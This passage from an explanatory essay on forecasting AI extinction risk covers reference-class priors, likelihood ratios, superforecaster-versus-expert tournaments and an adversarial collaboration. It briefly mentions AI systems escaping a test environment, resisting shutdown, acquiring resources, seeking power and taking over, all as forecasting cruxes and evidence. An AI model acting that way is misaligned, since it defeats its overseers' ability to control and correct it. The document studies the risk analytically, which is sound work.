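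Related pieces of evidence cause a similar problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, other companies reported similar incidents. Counting OpenAI's incident and two of the others at a ratio of 3 each multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the five-class prior to 42%. But the companies train and test their models in similar ways, so the later incidents were less surprising after the first. If the later two are each given a ratio of only 1.2, the combined ratio is 4.3 and the probability is about 10%.

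### Averaging with other people

The final step of the routine is to compare forecasts and reasoning with other people. The largest attempt at this for existential risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone, then in groups, and had incentives to be accurate and to share their best arguments.

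In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results. The post points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes these medians for AI from *The Economist*:

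| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would finish everyone off. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth. (This is rough, since a ratio of medians need not be anyone's actual view.)

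These medians already reflect what the participants knew about AI, so a judge should average them with an updated figure such as 7.4% rather than the 2.6% prior. The medians also include the chance that superhuman AI doesn't arrive in time. If both groups gave it a 50% chance of arriving in time, their extinction figures conditional on its arriving in time would be twice as high, at 6% and 0.76%. The arithmetic mean of 7.4%, 6% and 0.76% is 4.7%. The geometric pool, which is easier to justify for people's opinions than for reference classes, is 3.3%. Extremising would require an exponent that nobody can fit for this question.

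The participants did not end up near such an average. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. An outsider who can't tell which group is right can still reasonably average their forecasts, but few people in either group would have accepted the result.

Individual forecasters disagree too. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but that difference in definition seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25% and 2.1%.

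### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked questions with early deadlines, partly to find out whose long-range views deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

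| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

One can treat the two groups as rival models and use these results to revise their weights, as in Bayesian model averaging. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts made the full set 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did, which would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 98.5%. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Counting them as a single typical miss gives a ratio of 2.8 and raises the experts' weight to only 74%. The averaged probability of extinction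 by 2100 would rise from 1.7% to 2.3% with the 74% weight, or to 3.0% with the 98.5% weight.

This assumes that the group that is better at forecasting AI benchmarks is also better at judging extinction risk, but the tournament offers little evidence for this. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk, for AI or anything else. A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will solve Olympiad problems and still be right that this ability won't lead it to try to kill people.

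Although the superforecasters underestimated some technologies, they overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity. Their median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups would have done better on that question by assuming no change. Over the whole set of questions, a simple rule that predicted no change beat individual forecasters, as did one that extended the current trend. The institute partly attributes this to the number of questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

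Still, I would not rely on the missing correlation alone if the accuracy scores mix questions about hydrogen prices with questions about AI. The forecasters who misjudged AI erred in one direction and have kept doing so. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts quoted in the post see the period since 2022 as one big correlated failure and expect later forecasts to do better. I find that less convincing now that forecasters have had several years to notice and correct the error.

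The post's other explanation is more troubling for the routine. Perhaps starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the claim that models improve predictably with more computing power. If so, much of the problem is that the adjustments are small. A forecaster can start from 2.6% and still apply a ratio of 10 when the evidence warrants it. The choice of record also matters, because past benchmark scores give one answer if the forecaster expects the latest score to persist and another if they expect scores to keep rising.

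The benchmark errors therefore justify trusting superforecasters less about how fast AI will advance, and somewhat less about risks that depend on that speed. The errors are weak evidence about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

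### The 2026 panel and automated forecasts

The institute's more recent survey shows how much speed matters to forecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Experts also answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The scenario figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute and the others from Insider.gr:

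| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both groups' figures were roughly twice as high when they assumed rapid progress as when they were given no scenario. A superforecaster who became certain that progress would be rapid might therefore move from 2.4% to about 5%, which is still half the experts' figure for the same scenario. Misjudging speed can't explain the whole disagreement unless the forecasters have also misjudged how speed affects the risk.

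The two studies recruited different experts, so the drop in the experts' median from 12% in 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face incident became public. The superforecasters' median hardly changed.

The rapid scenario comes closest to the condition in the five-class example, that superhuman AI arrives. If a quarter of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, as the experts' medians in 2022 roughly imply, the 10% would correspond to a 2.5% chance of extinction. That is almost the same as the five-class prior, so the experts' evidence about AI would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The agreement is probably luck, given how many conversions the comparison requires, but it does show that a prior of a few percent isn't drastically different from what these experts believe.

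In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which a group of language models forecasts catastrophic events. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents it as a way to follow changes in risk almost as they happen. The economist Tim Harford reports in the *Financial Times* that the models put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

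It is unclear how much weight these forecasts deserve. The institute says the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, and Astral Codex Ten says AI forecasters equal or beat the top humans on traditional questions. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the platform's professional forecasters still beat individual bots as of May 2026. These comparisons all concern questions that resolve soon. The forecasting researchers consulted by Astral Codex Ten said that a model prompted to assume fast AI progress just gives higher numbers for everything about AI, without taking into account what that assumption implies.

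The models have also learned from many published human forecasts of AI risk, so averaging the dashboard with the human panel may count some of the same opinions twice. Harford sees an advantage in the dashboard's questions about smaller losses, which people can observe and which might help predict larger ones. As with the near-misses, their value as evidence depends on a link between small harms and extinction that nobody has measured.

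### Adding a step-by-step estimate

So far the inside view has entered as a likelihood ratio for particular evidence. Many people who study AI risk instead build a complete estimate from the mechanism. The best-known example is Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), whose six steps Bates later adapted for his survey. Carlsmith's first step, which Bates left out, is that people can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and he gave it 65%. His other probabilities were 80% for the incentives, 40% for the difficulty of alignment, 65% for damaging power-seeking, 40% for disempowerment and 95% for existential catastrophe:

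$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5.1\%$$

Leaving out Carlsmith's first step gives 7.9%, which is the better comparison for a prior that assumes superhuman AI arrives. Updating the 2.6% prior with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 gives about the same figure. The two are only loosely comparable because Carlsmith's outcome includes permanent disempowerment and the five-class example covers only extinction.

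Some researchers who build models of this kind argue that inside and outside views can hardly be merged. The arithmetic largely supports them. A model like Carlsmith's produces a final probability, and we can't turn it into a likelihood ratio without knowing what probability he would have given before thinking through the steps. If he would have said 1%, his reasoning multiplied the odds by 8.5, and applying that to the five-class prior gives 18%. If he would have said 50%, his reasoning was evidence of safety, and the same procedure gives 0.23%. He probably couldn't say which is closer, since he has never estimated the risk while knowing nothing about AI.

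One answer is to drop the ratio and treat the model as another component of the mixture. With half the weight on Carlsmith's 7.9% and half on the five classes, the result is 5.3%. This method is simple, and readers can change the weights. However, it can count the same evidence twice, because someone who puts disempowerment at 40% may have partly based that estimate on the extinction of the mammoths.

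Forecasters could also use reference classes inside the model, one step at a time. The record of companies releasing profitable products despite known safety problems is relevant to the step about incentives, and it includes far more cases than the arrival of a new intelligent species does. Nobody has a comparable record for the step where AI disempowers nearly everyone, so the method works best on the steps people argue about least. I think it is still the most promising of these answers, because it uses base rates where they are good and openly leaves the rest to judgment.

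### The quarrel over "outside view"

In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky complains that people end conversations by picking a reference class, announcing that they are taking the outside view, and declining to discuss anything specific to the case. Any detail the other person raises then looks like an example of the bias that the outside view is supposed to correct. The complaint is fair against someone who stops at the base rate, but it has less force against Tetlock's forecasters, who go on to adjust for the case.

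Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes a different objection in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). People use "outside view" to mean using reference classes, but also extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounds strange. Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports some of these methods in some settings. Calling them all "the outside view" makes the others seem supported too, so he suggests dropping the phrase and naming the method.

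His advice would clear up much of the confusion over what "the outside view" means here. Someone who says that the outside view puts extinction from AI at 0.38% is deferring to superforecasters, whose reasons may have been as specific to AI as Carlsmith's, while someone who says it puts the risk at 2.6% is averaging five reference classes. Two people forecasting an AI benchmark could both claim to take the outside view, even if one predicts no change and the other extends a steep trend.

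Freitas-Groff replies to critics of reference classes that a base rate is only a start, and that anyone with evidence about AI should use it to update the base rate. On this view, Yudkowsky can start at 2.6% and argue for a likelihood ratio of 100, which would bring him to 73%. A sceptic who wants to stay at 2.6% has to argue that everything we have learned about AI has a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.

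## Measuring how much of the published spread comes from the defaults

Two people can disagree about the danger from AI because they start from different reference classes or because they interpret the evidence about AI differently, and their published estimates rarely show which.

The figures quoted earlier run from 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction in the 2022 tournament, to 70%, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The odds differ by a factor of about 600, but the two estimates have different deadlines and conditions. Groups that answer the same question can be much closer. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the experts' and superforecasters' median odds for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 differed by a factor of only about 2.

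### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 participants, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to put that chance above 10%. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025.

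Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or yearly world output below a trillion dollars for at least a million years.

| Group | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.0000001% | 0.10% | 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.0001% | 0.12% | 2% |
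| Concerned, at the start | 4% | 25% | 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 2.4% | 20% | 55% |

The final medians differ by a factor of 208 in the odds. The sceptics' final forecasts differ from one another by a factor of about 20,000, so we can't assume that they all started from one default.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but only one reported changing a base rate, having learned more about how often animals went extinct after humans arrived. Three cited a stronger response to the danger from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another was as worried as before but had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one. The sixth gave no reason.

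It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end with both sides near where they began. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Making the answers comparable

All 22 people answered one question with one deadline, so mismatched questions can't explain the factor of 208. The factor does depend heavily on which question they answered:

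| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| The same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The very bad outcomes, all caused by AI, are extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in the typical country's life satisfaction from its recent 5.7 out of 10 to below 4. Widening the outcome shrinks the factor between the two groups' estimates from 208 to 6.5, and extending the deadline shrinks it to 1.6. The concerned group put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over later centuries. Comparing one person's estimate of extinction this century with another's estimate of disaster at any time could therefore show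 a large gap between two people who mostly agree.

The chance that AI gets built is also separate from how dangerous it would be, and the two groups nearly agreed on that chance. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's forecast by its own figure gives 0.13% for the sceptics and 22.7% for the concerned group, and the ratio of their odds rises slightly, to 220.

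But AI that meets this definition might still be much weaker than the superhuman AI in the five-class example. When the institute asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three sceptics said never. They expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. The sceptics' median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 and then not deploy it widely was 20%, against 4% for the concerned group. If the sceptics gave only a 10% chance to AI that dominant by 2100, their probability of catastrophe given its arrival would be 1.2%, and the factor would fall to about 24. The 10% is invented, so the size of this correction is a guess.

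People can also give different numbers for the same belief. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET at Georgetown University, describes a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asked whether a star could come up might answer 4/6. Their odds differ by a factor of ten, although both know the same things about the die. People who give a probability of doom in an interview seldom explain which of these questions they are answering.

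Even the time allowed for an answer can affect the gap between the groups. The institute asked both groups twice how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. With about ten minutes to answer, the medians were 37% for the concerned group and 0.32% for the sceptics, a factor of 183 in odds. With about an hour, and some clarifications to the question, they were 17% and 1.3%, a factor of 16. Medians of such small groups can be unstable. Still, if the gap can change this much between two versions of a question, we probably can't divide it precisely into defaults and evidence.

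### Why final forecasts don't reveal the defaults

Each person's final odds equal their default odds multiplied by the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence they have considered. Let *O* be someone's final odds, *D* their default odds and *L* that ratio, with 1 for the sceptic and 2 for the concerned person. Then

$$\ln\frac{O_2}{O_1} = \ln\frac{D_2}{D_1} + \ln\frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

and the share of the gap that comes from the defaults is

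$$s = \frac{\ln(D_2/D_1)}{\ln(O_2/O_1)}$$

Researchers can observe *O* but not *D* or *L*. In the invented cases below, each row ends with the same final forecasts of 0.12% and 20%:

| Sceptic's default odds | Sceptic's evidence | Concerned person's default odds | Concerned person's evidence | Share from defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | × 1.2 | 1 to 10 | × 2.5 | 86% |
| 1 to 50 | × 0.06 | 1 to 50 | × 12.5 | 0% |
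| 1 to 10,000 | × 12 | 1 to 1 | × 0.25 | 173% |

In the first row, the two people read the evidence similarly and disagree mainly about the default. In the second, they share a default and disagree only about the evidence. In the third, the evidence brings them closer together, so the difference between their defaults is larger than the gap that remains.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit several explanations equally well. Asking more people for their final forecasts doesn't help, since each one adds two unknowns. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that in debates about these risks it is very hard to find people who say "I'm starting from this belief." His institute's tournaments recorded many people's probabilities, but those were also final forecasts.

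Logarithms matter here because, in percentage points, the default's share of the gap depends on the order of the calculation. In the first row of the table, the sceptic's forecast rises from 0.12% to 10.7% if they adopt the other person's default and keep their own reading of the evidence. That is 53% of the gap. If they adopt the other person's reading of the evidence first, their forecast rises only to 0.25%, and the default accounts for the remaining 99% of the gap. On the logarithmic scale, the default accounts for 86% in either order.

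The line between default and evidence is also partly a convention, since Judge A can treat the expectation that AI will pursue goals as part of either. A's final forecast could be the same both ways, but the share attributed to the default would differ.

A theorem by Robert Aumann can't establish that the forecasters' defaults differed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under this theorem, rational Bayesians can't disagree if they have the same priors and common knowledge of each other's final probabilities and rationality. The participants in the collaboration still disagreed after discussing their forecasts for eight weeks. Their priors may have differed, but they may instead have doubted each other's rationality, as some of them plainly did. Even different priors wouldn't imply different defaults, because Aumann's priors cover everything,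 including how probable each piece of evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming. Two people who share a default of 1 to 50 but read the evidence differently therefore have different priors in his sense.

### Signs that the defaults differ

Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups started from different priors, one based on a slowly changing world and the other on a more intelligent species, and then got little new evidence from talking to each other. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One group thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humans had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

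Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other's own list. The sceptics also read material on the case for concern and questioned specialists in AI risk, but their median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2.

This fits the default explanation, but it fits others too. A sceptic may have understood an argument and still found it weak. Many of the sceptics' reasons were judgments about evidence of this kind. They said that killing everyone is hard and that AI has no particular reason to want to. Three of them said their main disagreement with the other group was over the long chain of events needed for extinction.

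A concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, noticed that the two sides built their estimates in opposite directions. Sceptics listed the things that had to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants listed the things that had to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires four steps, each with a 20% chance, its probability is 0.16%. If survival requires four things, each with a 95% chance, the probability that at least one fails is about 19%. These results are close to the two groups' final medians, and neither calculation uses a base rate. The choice of list may itself reflect a default, since people tend to ask for an explanation of whatever they don't expect, but it could equally come from a view about how AI works.

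The concerned group also put less trust in reference classes than the default explanation suggests. Several argued that AI will change the world too much for base rates to be a useful guide. A participant under the alias Wesley said he relied on specific arguments because the reference classes were less useful than usual. If he described his reasoning accurately, most of his forecast came from evidence.

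### One event, opposite updates

Two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, gave the clearest sign that people read the evidence differently. The institute asked what would follow if the world economy grew to at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by 2070. Vincent gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if this happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because such growth would mean that AI had become very powerful. Stella gave 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. She reasoned that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so such growth would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

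Vincent gave the growth a 35% chance, so his overall probability of catastrophe was about 30%, and learning of the growth would multiply his odds by 3.5. Stella's overall probability was about 10%, and the same news would divide her odds by 11. The likelihood ratios implied by their forecasts for this one event therefore differ by a factor of almost 40.

Of the 22 participants, ten thought the growth would increase risk, eight thought it would reduce risk, and four expected no effect. Given how much they disagree about this one piece of news, they are unlikely to agree about everything else they know and differ only in their starting estimates.

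### The question that would narrow the gap most

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. The table gives the groups' medians for this question and some others:

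| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
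| Theorists find a convincing solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not describe anyone's actual beliefs.)

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that resolving the first question would close about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. In their example, a sceptic, Blake, is at 0.2% and a concerned participant, Yael, is at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Yael would go up to 30.5% after a yes and down to 19.4% after a no, while Blake would barely move. Yael gave a yes a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, and the geometric mean of their odds is a 22% chance. Weighting the gap after a yes by 22% and the gap after a no by 78% gives an expected gap of 21.5 points by their calculation, or about 21.7 from the rounded forecasts.

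Nearly all of this convergence comes from using 22% in place of Yael's own 31.5%. With her own figure, the two possible answers average out to the 22.9% she started with, as they must if her probabilities are consistent. The 5% therefore reflects a disagreement about what evaluators will find. The other 95% combines the effect of the defaults with disagreements about evidence that both people already have and about everything that might happen after 2030, so it doesn't measure the defaults alone.

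The question has until the end of 2030 to resolve. A sceptic who put a yes at 1% in 2023 has good reason to raise that figure after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But the break-in doesn't meet the conditions by itself. An evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities, and escaping from a badly built test is different from surviving an attempt to switch the model off.

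A yes would not settle the argument either. In the table, the median sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, to 1%, though an appendix to the study describes a smaller median change, to 0.25%. James, a sceptic, warned that models might only barely have the abilities, and that a yes would lead people to improve their safeguards. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system willing to show its testers such abilities is probably aligned. Most of the participants who expected a large change would have raised their estimates.

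### Selection and peers

The institute chose people for their disagreement, so the factor of 208 is a poor measure of how far apart experts and forecasters usually are. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Choosing people with extreme final forecasts also tends to select those whose default and evidence point the same way. Someone who starts from the extinction of the mammoths but finds the technical arguments for danger weak might end up at 3%, and would have belonged in neither group. Such people would be very useful for separating the effects of defaults from those of evidence.

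Peers also influence the forecasts. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the superforecasters' median reached 5%. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their forecast.

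Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That would be sensible, but it makes the decomposition harder. If a sceptic's 0.12% partly reflects what other superforecasters say, it includes their defaults and evidence as well as the sceptic's own, so the eleven forecasts in a group are not independent.

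### The implied-weight test

Under arithmetic pooling, a class with weight *w* and rate *r* sets a minimum of *w r* for the prior. Turned round, this shows how much weight a low prior *P* leaves for a pessimistic class:

$$w \le \frac{P}{r}$$

Someone whose prior is 0.12% can give the species class in the high-rate variant a weight of at most 0.12 / 67, or just under 0.18%. They must be more than 99.8% sure that it is the wrong class for AI. At the lower rate of 6.69%, the limit on the weight is 1.8%.

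Wesley made much the same point in the collaboration, saying that the conflict between reference classes should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". The test does show when a sceptic has not given the species class the reasonable weight they claim to have given it.

However, 0.12% was the sceptics' final forecast, and the test applies to a prior. A sceptic who has found strong evidence of safety could have started much higher:

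| Likelihood ratio of the sceptic's evidence | Prior needed to end at 0.12% | Most weight at 67% | Most weight at 6.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 1/3 | 0.36% | 0.54% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 10.7% | 16% | no limit |

The limit also depends on the chance that superhuman AI arrives, because the species rate assumes that it exists. With the sceptics' 90% chance of powerful AI, the first limit at 67% becomes 0.20%. If they gave the kind of AI in the five-class example only a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, the limit would become 1.8%.

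The same reasoning applies to the concerned group. At the lower species rate, even someone who puts all the weight on species needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 3.5 to reach 20%. In the high-rate variant, a 28% weight on species is enough to reach 20% if the other four classes share the rest equally.

The test shows what each side is committed to, though not what anyone's default was. A sceptic at 0.12% needs at least one of four things, each easier to argue about than the figure itself: strong evidence of safety, near-certainty that AI is unlike a new species, doubt that superhuman AI will arrive, or a pooling rule that lets low rates dominate.

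### Tools, agents and emergence

Other research traces the dispute to beliefs about AI. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these concepts. This suggests that some of the spread comes from people who haven't considered the same arguments, so explaining those arguments to them might narrow it.

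The collaboration is a reason to doubt that learning the arguments would narrow the spread much. Its sceptics learned them, including the one about instrumental convergence, and hardly changed their estimates. But most of these sceptics were superforecasters, so AI experts might respond differently.

In December 2025, Truong and colleagues published a study of arguments made on podcasts. They traced the dispute over existential risk to a disagreement about whether a system does what its makers built it to do (design) or behaves in ways that arise from the interaction of many parts and may surprise its makers (emergence). Podcast guests speak to an audience, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced their estimates.

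Both studies count against the simple story that one side remembers the mammoths and the other harmless inventions. But they don't rule out the default explanation, because these beliefs also determine which reference class seems natural. Someone who thinks of AI as a designed tool will compare it to products and inventions, as Judge B does, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will compare it to a new species. The belief could then affect the forecast through the default, the evidence, or both if the person counts it twice.

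### How a study could separate them

A better study would ask participants for their default and their evidence separately, and fix the boundary between the two in advance. It could use the outcome from the five-class example, extinction within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI, so that differences over the deadline and the chance of arrival don't affect the comparison. It should recruit people from across the range of opinion and collect their answers before they talk to each other.

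Participants would first give a rate and a weight for each reference class, using an agreed list of features, and the researchers would calculate the default from these. Participants would then go through a list of evidence about AI and estimate the probability of each item twice, once assuming a catastrophe is coming and once assuming it isn't, taking the listed features and all earlier items as given. Finally, they would give an overall forecast without seeing the calculation.

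Suppose a sceptic's answers imply a default of 1 to 200 and evidence that halves the odds, and a concerned person's imply a default of 1 to 20 and evidence that multiplies them by 4. Their final forecasts are again 0.12% and 20%:

| | Sceptic | Concerned person | Factor between them | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default odds | 1 to 200 | 1 to 20 | 10 | 43% |
| Evidence | × 0.5 | × 4 | 8 | 39% |
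| Unexplained | × 0.48 | × 1.25 | 2.6 | 18% |
| Final odds | 0.0012 | 0.25 | 208 | 100% |

The unexplained part is the spread from sources the answers don't cover, such as deference to peers or inconsistency. If it were larger than the other two parts, the researchers would learn that people don't form these estimates by updating a default.

The main weakness is that participants cannot forget what they already think about AI. Someone who is sure that the answer is 20% may choose class weights that produce it. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to read about the animals that died out after humans arrived, and half to read about feared inventions that never caused an extinction, before anyone makes a forecast. If the final forecasts of the two halves differed, the starting class would have caused the difference. The experiment would show how much a default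 can be changed, which may be very little in people who have argued about AI for years.

Asking everyone again a month later, without reminding them of their answers, would show how much of each component is noise. This check should come before any claim about each component's share of the spread, given how far the medians moved between the ten-minute and one-hour versions of a single question.

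## Deciding whether to report one number, a range or none

With equal weights, the five-class example gives a prior of 2.6% under arithmetic pooling and 0.48% under geometric pooling. In the high-rate variant, arithmetic pooling gives 14.7%. A forecaster with these results can publish the 2.6%, the range from 0.48% to 14.7%, or no number at all if they think no figure is good enough.

### The case for publishing nothing

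In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reissued in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities in public policy, but not to academic or private forecasting. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they could reasonably accept, so an official who bans the open release of AI models because of a probability must be able to explain where that probability came from.

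"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" identifies only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can cite the record of similar cases, but extinction from AI has no adequate reference class. A forecaster can also derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a theory like that for AI. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which amounts to guessing without a record or a theory to support it.

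Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record reveals almost nothing about how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never reports a probability below 1%. It would take about 100 million questions to show that the other is better under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under a squared-error score. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate the probability of rare disasters and still have an excellent record.

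Critics also object that numbers give guesses false authority. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that most probabilities people hear from experts, such as the odds of surviving an operation, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume that the next one does too. A client whose financial adviser gave a portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the danger from AI at 10% to 20%. That number is much easier to quote than his warning, reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

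### Testing the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". Insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, whereas the five class rates differ by a factor of more than 1,200. That spread is a good reason to distrust the second decimal place of a combined prior, and perhaps the first digit. But if the problem is one of degree, the natural response is to report more uncertainty, and reporting no number at all requires a further argument.

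One objection is that the usual reference classes provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The five-class prior doesn't need evidence about whether people will build it, because it assumes that superhuman AI arrives. The objection about control is harder to answer, because only the species class contains anything like a loss of control, and most of that evidence comes from a single newcomer species.

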